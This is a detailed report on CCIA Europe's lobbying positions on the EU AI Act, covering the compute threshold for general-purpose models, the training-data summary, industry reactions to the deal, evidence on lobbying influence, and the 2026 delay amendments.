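The researchers also called a standard legal disclaimer a "dangerous loophole", because a large developer could use one to pass all responsibility to customers with fewer resources. The Council's Article 4c went further than a disclaimer by requiring good faith and action against misuse. But a model with so many uses is easy to misuse, and a regulator would have had to prove that the provider had reason to expect it.

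The two arguments are compatible, because many risks depend on use and sometimes only the developer can reduce them. The adopted Act reflects both by keeping the high-risk rules for uses and adding duties for model developers. The European Commission justifies the model rules partly on the ground that downstream companies must understand a model to integrate it and meet their own obligations. CCIA Europe had accepted that reasoning when it supported information-sharing, but only for high-risk uses.

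CCIA Europe used ChatGPT as its example of misplaced duties, arguing that transparency duties and safeguards against illegal content should apply to the chatbot and not to GPT-3, the underlying model. This makes sense for the duty to tell people they are talking to a machine, which only the chatbot's operator can do. It is less convincing for illegal content, because a developer can train a model to refuse some requests before releasing it to customers. The change would not have relieved OpenAI of these duties, because it made both the model and the chatbot.

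### The computing threshold and the "glass ceiling"

The threshold of 10^25 counts the arithmetic operations a computer performs while training a model. A common estimate multiplies the number of parameters, the values a model adjusts as it learns, by the number of tokens, the word fragments it learns from, and then by six:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^25 operations, just above the threshold. Training one with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6.3 × 10^24, which is below it. The smaller model would cross the threshold at about 24 trillion tokens, so whether a model crosses it depends on the amount of training as well as the model's size. Both examples are well below the presidency's 10^26.

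In its October letter, CCIA Europe wrote that there was "no evidence of any correlation" between risk and the size of providers. But the computing threshold applies to models rather than providers, so it covers a small company's very large model and leaves out a very large company's small ones. CCIA Europe also wrote that a small company "can cause huge damage", which is a reason to cover more models. It said appropriate safety requirements should apply to everyone, but it had opposed a layer of duties for all foundation models in July, and in October it opposed one for only the largest. If legislators had followed both requests, no safety duties would have applied specifically to foundation models.

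The letter's best-known phrase, the "glass ceiling", refers to the fear that European companies would stop growing to avoid the extra duties. This fear was most plausible for the threshold based on business users, which a company could have crossed by selling its product well. Article 51 dropped that threshold as an automatic trigger, but the number of business users is still one factor the Commission considers when it designates a model. The computing threshold is less of an obstacle to growth, because a start-up can gain any number of customers without training a larger model, and a company that can pay for 10^25 operations can probably afford to test the resulting model. According to the European Commission, companies that adapt someone else's model take on a model provider's duties only in exceptional cases.

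Some civil society groups thought uniform rules were the greater threat to small companies. Creative Commons' *CC and Communia Statement on Transparency in the EU AI Act* (2023), published on the same day as CCIA Europe's letter, supported lighter transparency duties for small and non-commercial developers, warning that otherwise only a few large companies might be able to develop AI.

CCIA Europe had a stronger case when it doubted that any fixed threshold would separate dangerous models from safe ones. It pointed to the DSA, where legislators had debated the threshold for 18 months and some governments later found that it excluded services they considered risky. Genna likewise reports a widespread belief that computing power alone will not determine how powerful future models are. Better training methods can make a model below the threshold as capable as an older one above it. The Act therefore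 only presumes that a model above the threshold poses systemic risk. A provider can argue that its model does not, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold. This flexibility creates uncertainty, and Genna warns that the Commission's wide discretion could let it conduct industrial policy.

The letter also predicted that asymmetric rules would become outdated "within a few years, if not months". Legislators expected the Act's compute threshold to need updating as algorithms and hardware improved, according to a recital reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu. The threshold was still 10^25 floating-point operations in the consolidated text of July 2026, almost three years after the letter. The prediction may still have been right, because as computing gets cheaper, more developers cross a fixed threshold that legislators meant for the most advanced models.

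Experience since August 2025 suggests that the system is at least workable. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, a provider has to report to the Commission once it knows that a model it is building belongs to the most advanced group, and most of the relevant companies have signed the code of practice. The Commission's AI Office has discussed compliance with them in technical meetings. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has also been able to demand access to a model, fine a provider up to 3% of global turnover or have a model withdrawn. But this is the regulator's own account, and it does not include how many models are above the threshold or whether any dangerous ones are below it.

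### The training-data summary

CCIA Europe opposed the training-data summary on legal and practical grounds. Its legal argument was that Article 4 of the EU's Copyright Directive already lets rights holders refuse the use of their works for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections of material. CCIA Europe argued that a further duty after training was therefore unnecessary, and that it did not belong in a law on safety and fundamental rights.

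The right to refuse is hard to enforce if nobody outside the company knows what it used, because a newspaper that has opted out cannot easily tell whether a developer respected its choice. Some rights holders also wanted payment for the use of their work, a question the Act leaves open. Creative Commons and its co-signatories agreed with CCIA Europe that the existing copyright exceptions were suitable for AI training, but they wanted more transparency, and not only about copyrighted material.

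CCIA Europe's practical objection was that many developers train on data from the entire open web, so the duty to summarise copyrighted training data "would amount to disclosing all the content on the internet". The Parliament had asked for a "sufficiently detailed summary", not a copy or a full list. Creative Commons also considered a list of every item impractical, but concluded that legislators should clarify the duty rather than drop it. A stronger objection would have been that developers would first have to work out which of billions of web pages were under copyright. The final text avoids this difficulty by requiring a summary of all training content, which makes the duty broader but easier to meet.

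CCIA Europe also feared for trade secrets, because the choice of data can give a developer an advantage over its competitors. The Commission's template, published in July 2025, is meant to limit both problems. For data collected from the web, most developers have to name only the top 10% of domains by the amount of content taken, and smaller companies name fewer. A developer can produce such a list, so the claim of impossibility does not hold for the duty as the Commission applies it. However, a rights holder whose site falls outside the top 10% may learn little from the list.

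It is much less clear how useful the summaries are in practice. The Commission's 2026 account of its enforcement work focuses on systemic risks and does not discuss the summaries. The Commission also confirms that providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to publish theirs, so the summaries for many older models are not yet due.

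## Reactions to the deal and the evidence of influence

### The statements of December 2023 and February 2024

CCIA Europe published *AI Act Negotiations Result in Half-Baked EU Deal* (2023) on 9 December, within hours of the political deal. It acknowledged the negotiators' hard work but complained that they had given up "future-proof AI legislation" for a quick agreement. It welcomed "a number of" improvements and named one, which allowed developers to show that a system did not pose a high risk. CCIA Europe had asked for such a test in July.

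CCIA Europe's main complaint was that the deal departed from the Commission's risk-based approach. It objected to "stringent obligations" on developers of the technologies that underpin other companies' systems, which in practice meant general-purpose models. It also said that the Act would impose strict requirements on some low-risk systems and ban others, but it gave no examples.

In the statement, CCIA Europe called slower innovation "likely" but said only that an exodus of European AI companies and talent "could" follow. Daniel Friedlaender, the head of office, warned of "potentially disastrous consequences for the European economy", and Boniface de Champris said the Act might chase away the "European champions" the EU hoped to create. Meyer (2023), in *A lot of people aren't happy with Europe's new AI Act*, a Fortune newsletter, left out some of this caution, reporting that CCIA claimed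 the Act would cause an exodus.

CCIA Europe also complained that crucial details were still missing. Negotiators had indeed left much of the drafting for later, which made the economic damage even harder to predict.

CCIA Europe (2024) was much milder when the member states' diplomats endorsed a full text on 2 February 2024, calling the endorsement an "important step". De Champris said many rules remained unclear and "could slow down" the development and roll-out of AI, but he did not mention an exodus or economic disaster. Brussels Signal's *Not so smart* (2024) reported that the association's officials supported the regulation in principle. The text was almost final by then, but guidelines and technical standards were still to come. CCIA Europe offered to help the Commission's new AI Office put the rules into practice.

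### How other associations reacted

Several other associations shared CCIA Europe's main complaint. DIGITALEUROPE's *A milestone agreement, but at what cost?* (2023) said the "last-minute attempt to regulate foundation models" had overturned the risk-based approach. DOT Europe (2023), which represents internet companies, was "disappointed by the significant departure" from that approach. Its statement is dated 7 December, before the negotiations ended, so either the date is wrong or the association wrote the statement before the deal was reached.

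The German digital association Bitkom (2023) criticized the deal at least as harshly as CCIA Europe did. It called the deal a political success "at the expense of the economy and society" and objected that the law regulated general-purpose models regardless of their use. It supported codes of practice but complained that they would cover only a small part of the requirements.

The European Tech Alliance, which represents European technology companies, welcomed the deal. According to MLex's *European Tech Alliance voices support for EU AI Act trilogue agreement* (2023), its secretary general, Victoria de Posson, said it appreciated that negotiators had regulated high-risk uses while avoiding "overly burdensome rules". De Posson had earlier handled AI policy at CCIA. The alliance's members had less to fear from rules aimed at the largest model developers, which may explain why its reaction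 differed from CCIA's.

The critical statements are not fully independent, because large American companies belong to all three of CCIA, DIGITALEUROPE and DOT Europe. Business opinion was also more divided once a full text existed. The Parliament approved the Act by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament welcomes progress represented by agreement on legislation on artificial intelligence* (2024). BusinessEurope (2024), the main European employers' federation, said on the day of the vote that the Act "rightly maintains a risk-based framework", which contradicted CCIA Europe's central charge. But it shared the concern about legal certainty, because so much depended on later guidelines and secondary legislation. BSA, the software industry's association, also commended the Parliament in *Closer and Stronger* (2024).

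### Testing the economic forecasts

CCIA Europe's December statement contains no study, figures or example of a company that planned to leave. It also gives no date by which the damage should appear, so nobody could say when the forecast had failed. DIGITALEUROPE did cite a compliance cost of about €300,000 for a company of 50 people. That figure came from a study supporting the Commission's impact assessment of the original proposal, so it did not reflect the cost of the rules that negotiators had just agreed.

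The Act's scope also weakens the prediction of an exodus, because the Act applies to providers that sell AI systems in the EU wherever they are based. A start-up that moved from Paris to San Francisco would still have to comply when it sold to European customers. The Act therefore gives companies more reason to delay or skip a European launch than to move their offices.

The best-known European developer, the French company Mistral, continued to attract investment. Meyer's newsletter, published two days after CCIA Europe's statement, also reported that Mistral had raised €385 million at a valuation of $2 billion, in a round led by two American venture capital firms. In September 2025, a month after the rules for general-purpose models began to apply, Mistral raised a further €1.7 billion at a valuation of €11.7 billion. But one company's funding does not show how the whole sector fared, and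 Mistral might have raised even more without the Act. It was also among the companies that asked for a two-year delay in 2025.

Delayed products are better evidence that regulation can affect which products Europeans get, but the best-known cases involve other laws and predate the AI Act's entry into force. In June 2024 Apple said it would hold back Apple Intelligence features in the EU because of the Digital Markets Act. Meta postponed its AI assistant the same month after the Irish data protection regulator objected to the company's plan to train models on users' posts.

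Even complete investment figures for 2025 and 2026 could not isolate the Act's effect. The duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not fine providers until August 2026. The requirements for Annex III systems will not apply until December 2027, and until then they can affect investment only through companies' expectations, which changed as the EU debated a delay.

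Other causes were at work throughout. Börje Ekholm, the head of the telecoms company Ericsson, blames a "fully fragmented" European market for companies' lack of scale, according to The Next Web's *Europe’s biggest tech CEOs have formed a standing lobby group*. Comparing them with British companies would not isolate the Act's effect, since many British companies sell to the EU and must follow the Act too.

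### Meetings and access

After the Parliament's vote in March 2024, Thierry Breton, the commissioner responsible for the Act, declared "Democracy one, Lobby zero", as Brussels Signal's *Digital enforcer Breton takes a bow as European Parliament approves AI Act* (2024) reports. Corporate Europe Observatory had subtitled its November 2023 investigation "How Big Tech undermined the AI Act". The investigation relies mainly on meeting counts, documents released on request and interviews.

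*The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine* (Schyns, 2023), a study for Corporate Europe Observatory, found 1,012 lobby meetings on AI that MEPs had recorded by mid-January 2023. Companies and trade associations accounted for 56% of them, and academics, researchers and civil society for about a quarter. The Observatory later reported that the industry share rose to two-thirds (185 of 277 meetings) between January and early October 2023. The imbalance was greater at the Commission, where 84 of the 97 AI meetings that senior officials held in 2023 were with industry.

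These figures show unequal access, but the parliamentary data are incomplete. Schyns notes that only the MEPs leading the negotiations for the Parliament or their political group had to report meetings. Their assistants, who do much of the drafting, did not. No member of the far-right Identity and Democracy group reported a single meeting on AI, which Schyns considers highly doubtful. Meeting counts also don't show how much each meeting mattered. The consumer organisation BEUC had 18 meetings with MEPs, second only to Google's 28, and was still unhappy with the final deal.

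Microsoft sent member states an updated position on a tiered system for foundation models on 13 October 2023, four days before the press reported that negotiators were considering one. The Observatory concluded that the company had inside knowledge of the talks. CCIA Europe's letter on the same subject is dated 19 October, two days after those reports, so its timing does not suggest similar access.

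Neither investigation names CCIA Europe. The ten organisations with the most meetings in Schyns's count include DOT Europe, with nine, but not CCIA. One direct record of CCIA Europe's access is in Ireland's lobbying register, Lobbying.ie, where *Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA Europe)* lists a meeting with James Geoghegan, a member of the Irish parliament, about compliance deadlines and changes to the AI Act. The meeting concerned amendments proposed after the Act's adoption, so it is not evidence about the original negotiations.

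Findings about large technology companies do not automatically apply to their trade association, because the companies sometimes disagreed. In October 2023 Microsoft wanted rules for only the most capable foundation models. Google and CCIA Europe wanted negotiators to reject the extra tier for advanced models. The adopted Act did not fully satisfy either company.

Microsoft's proposal for exemptions from high-risk status was also closer to the final rule than CCIA Europe's. Microsoft proposed that companies assess their own systems and show regulators the result on request. The Act requires this and registration, whereas CCIA Europe had wanted a voluntary process.

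### Others who wanted the same changes

The US government made several of CCIA Europe's arguments in an informal diplomatic document to the Czech presidency of the Council. The document, *U.S. Non-Paper regarding the September 2022 Revisions*, asked for an individual assessment of each system's risks, including the likelihood and size of any harm. It also said that applying the Act's risk-management duties to every provider of general-purpose AI would be "very burdensome, technically difficult and in some cases impossible", because a provider may know little about how customers use its system. CCIA Europe used much the same reasoning in July 2023 to argue for placing most duties on deployers.

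The US paper came ten months before CCIA Europe's most detailed requests, but CCIA had wanted a narrow high-risk category since 2020, so the dates do not show who persuaded whom. The US government also had separate interests, such as wider exceptions for cooperation between governments and a role for American bodies in setting technical standards.

The table shows who else made CCIA Europe's main requests, according to the US paper and the Observatory's investigations.

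| CCIA Europe's request in 2023 | Others with similar requests |
|---|---|
| A risk test for listed high-risk uses | US government, Microsoft, Uber |
| Main duties for companies that put general-purpose AI to high-risk uses | US government, Google, Microsoft, Aleph Alpha |
| No obligation to involve independent experts | Microsoft; the US government wanted them only "sufficiently" independent |
| Exemption for models that a company keeps for its own services | Microsoft, for models not placed on the market |
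| No summary of copyrighted training data | Google, Microsoft, Meta |
| No extra tier for the most advanced models | Google |

Some governments and officials already held similar views, which makes it harder to credit any one association with the result. Council minutes that Schyns obtained show that in May 2022 some member states wanted to leave general-purpose AI out of the law. The Commission had at first seen no need to define it, "as only high-risk use is regulated". However, lobbying may have partly shaped these views, since Facebook had told the Commission in October 2021 that it was in touch with member states and MEPs about the Act.

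During the December 2023 talks, Corporate Europe Observatory attributed the resistance of France, Germany and Italy in the dispute over foundation models to "Big Tech's intense lobbying", but its later account gives European start-ups a much larger part. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) reports that the German developer Aleph Alpha argued for regulating only the applications of AI models, and that the German government adopted this position. The company's founder had met the whole cabinet at a retreat in August 2023. Verfassungsblog's *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (2023) also says that the three governments acted under pressure from Aleph Alpha and Mistral, although it takes much of its evidence on lobbying from the Observatory.

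European and American interests partly overlapped. Mistral was negotiating a partnership with Microsoft while it lobbied for looser rules, according to MLex's *Mistral AI, Microsoft talks overlapped with lobbying EU AI Act*. This makes it difficult to divide the credit between the two camps, and even harder to identify CCIA Europe's share.

Academic research has not settled the question either. *AI Regulation in the European Union* (2023) examines what companies and other non-state groups wanted from the Act, not how much they influenced it. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024) lists several sources of pressure, including technology companies, the German open-source group LAION and President Macron, who openly sought exemptions for open-source developers such as Mistral.

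A later study of the AI industry's influence on regulation found that "regulation stifles innovation" and "red tape" were dominant themes, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*. CCIA Europe used both arguments repeatedly, but they are also common in politics, so a minister who repeats them may have learned them elsewhere.

### From the call for a pause to the 2026 amendments

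CCIA Europe lobbied again on 26 June 2025, asking EU leaders meeting in Brussels to "stop the clock" on the Act until the missing guidance and standards were ready. The duties for general-purpose models were due to apply on 2 August, and the code of practice meant to help companies comply was already late. "Europe cannot lead on AI with one foot on the brake," said Friedlaender. The association warned that a rushed start would endanger a €3.4 trillion boost to the EU economy by 2030. That figure was the Commission's projection of what AI could add, and did not estimate how much of that gain might be lost because of the Act.

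The idea of a pause already had political support. Agence Europe reported that interest was growing in Poland, the Czech Republic and Germany. Sweden's prime minister had also asked for a pause, according to a Reuters report carried by KFGO. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, had said in early June that the EU should not rule out postponing parts of the Act if standards were late.

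On 4 July, however, a Commission spokesperson ruled out any pause or grace period, as IAPP's *European Commission holds firm on AI Act implementation timeline* reports. The duties for general-purpose models took effect in August as planned.

CCIA Europe had more success with the high-risk rules. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital laws. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back* (2026) compares the package with industry papers and, unlike the earlier investigations, quotes CCIA. CCIA's "first priority" was a delay until at least 12 months after the relevant guidance, codes or standards became available. DIGITALEUROPE's request was nearly identical in substance and wording, and Meta wanted a pause in the whole Act. The comparison therefore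 links CCIA to the demand for a delay but does not separate its influence from that of DIGITALEUROPE and Meta.

Industry has said little in response to such findings. Google and Meta did not respond to Schyns's questions in 2023, and Microsoft said it was unable to comment. The Business and Human Rights Centre, which asks companies to answer allegations against them, invited CCIA to respond to the 2026 analysis and to a second report on a different law, but CCIA declined to comment. Several others, including Apple, DIGITALEUROPE and the European Tech Alliance, rejected the claims in the second report.

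When the Parliament's committees settled their position on the amendments, CCIA Europe's *AI Omnibus* statement welcomed the new deadlines of December 2027 for Annex III systems and August 2028 for high-risk AI in products that EU law already regulates. It also asked for a 12-month grace period for labelling AI-generated content.

Negotiators agreed on the amendments on 7 May 2026 and kept the two delays. CCIA Europe's statement on the deal, *AI Omnibus* (2026), called the delays "the bare minimum". It objected that negotiators had refused the 12-month grace period and kept the registration duty for systems that providers consider not high-risk. The Observatory and LobbyControl had cited the Commission's proposal to abolish that duty as evidence of industry influence, but the final law kept it.

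*Deal over EU's AI omnibus package represents political victory for business* (Newman, 2026) presents the agreement as part of a wider competitiveness drive that followed a 2024 report by Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank. The Next Web credits lobbying only in part, noting that Germany had also been pushing. It also reports that a new lobby group of technology executives met the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, about a week before the institutions began moving towards a deal. But the Commission had proposed the delay five months before that meeting.

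There was also a practical reason for the delay, as the technical standards companies needed to comply with the high-risk rules were still missing in May 2026.
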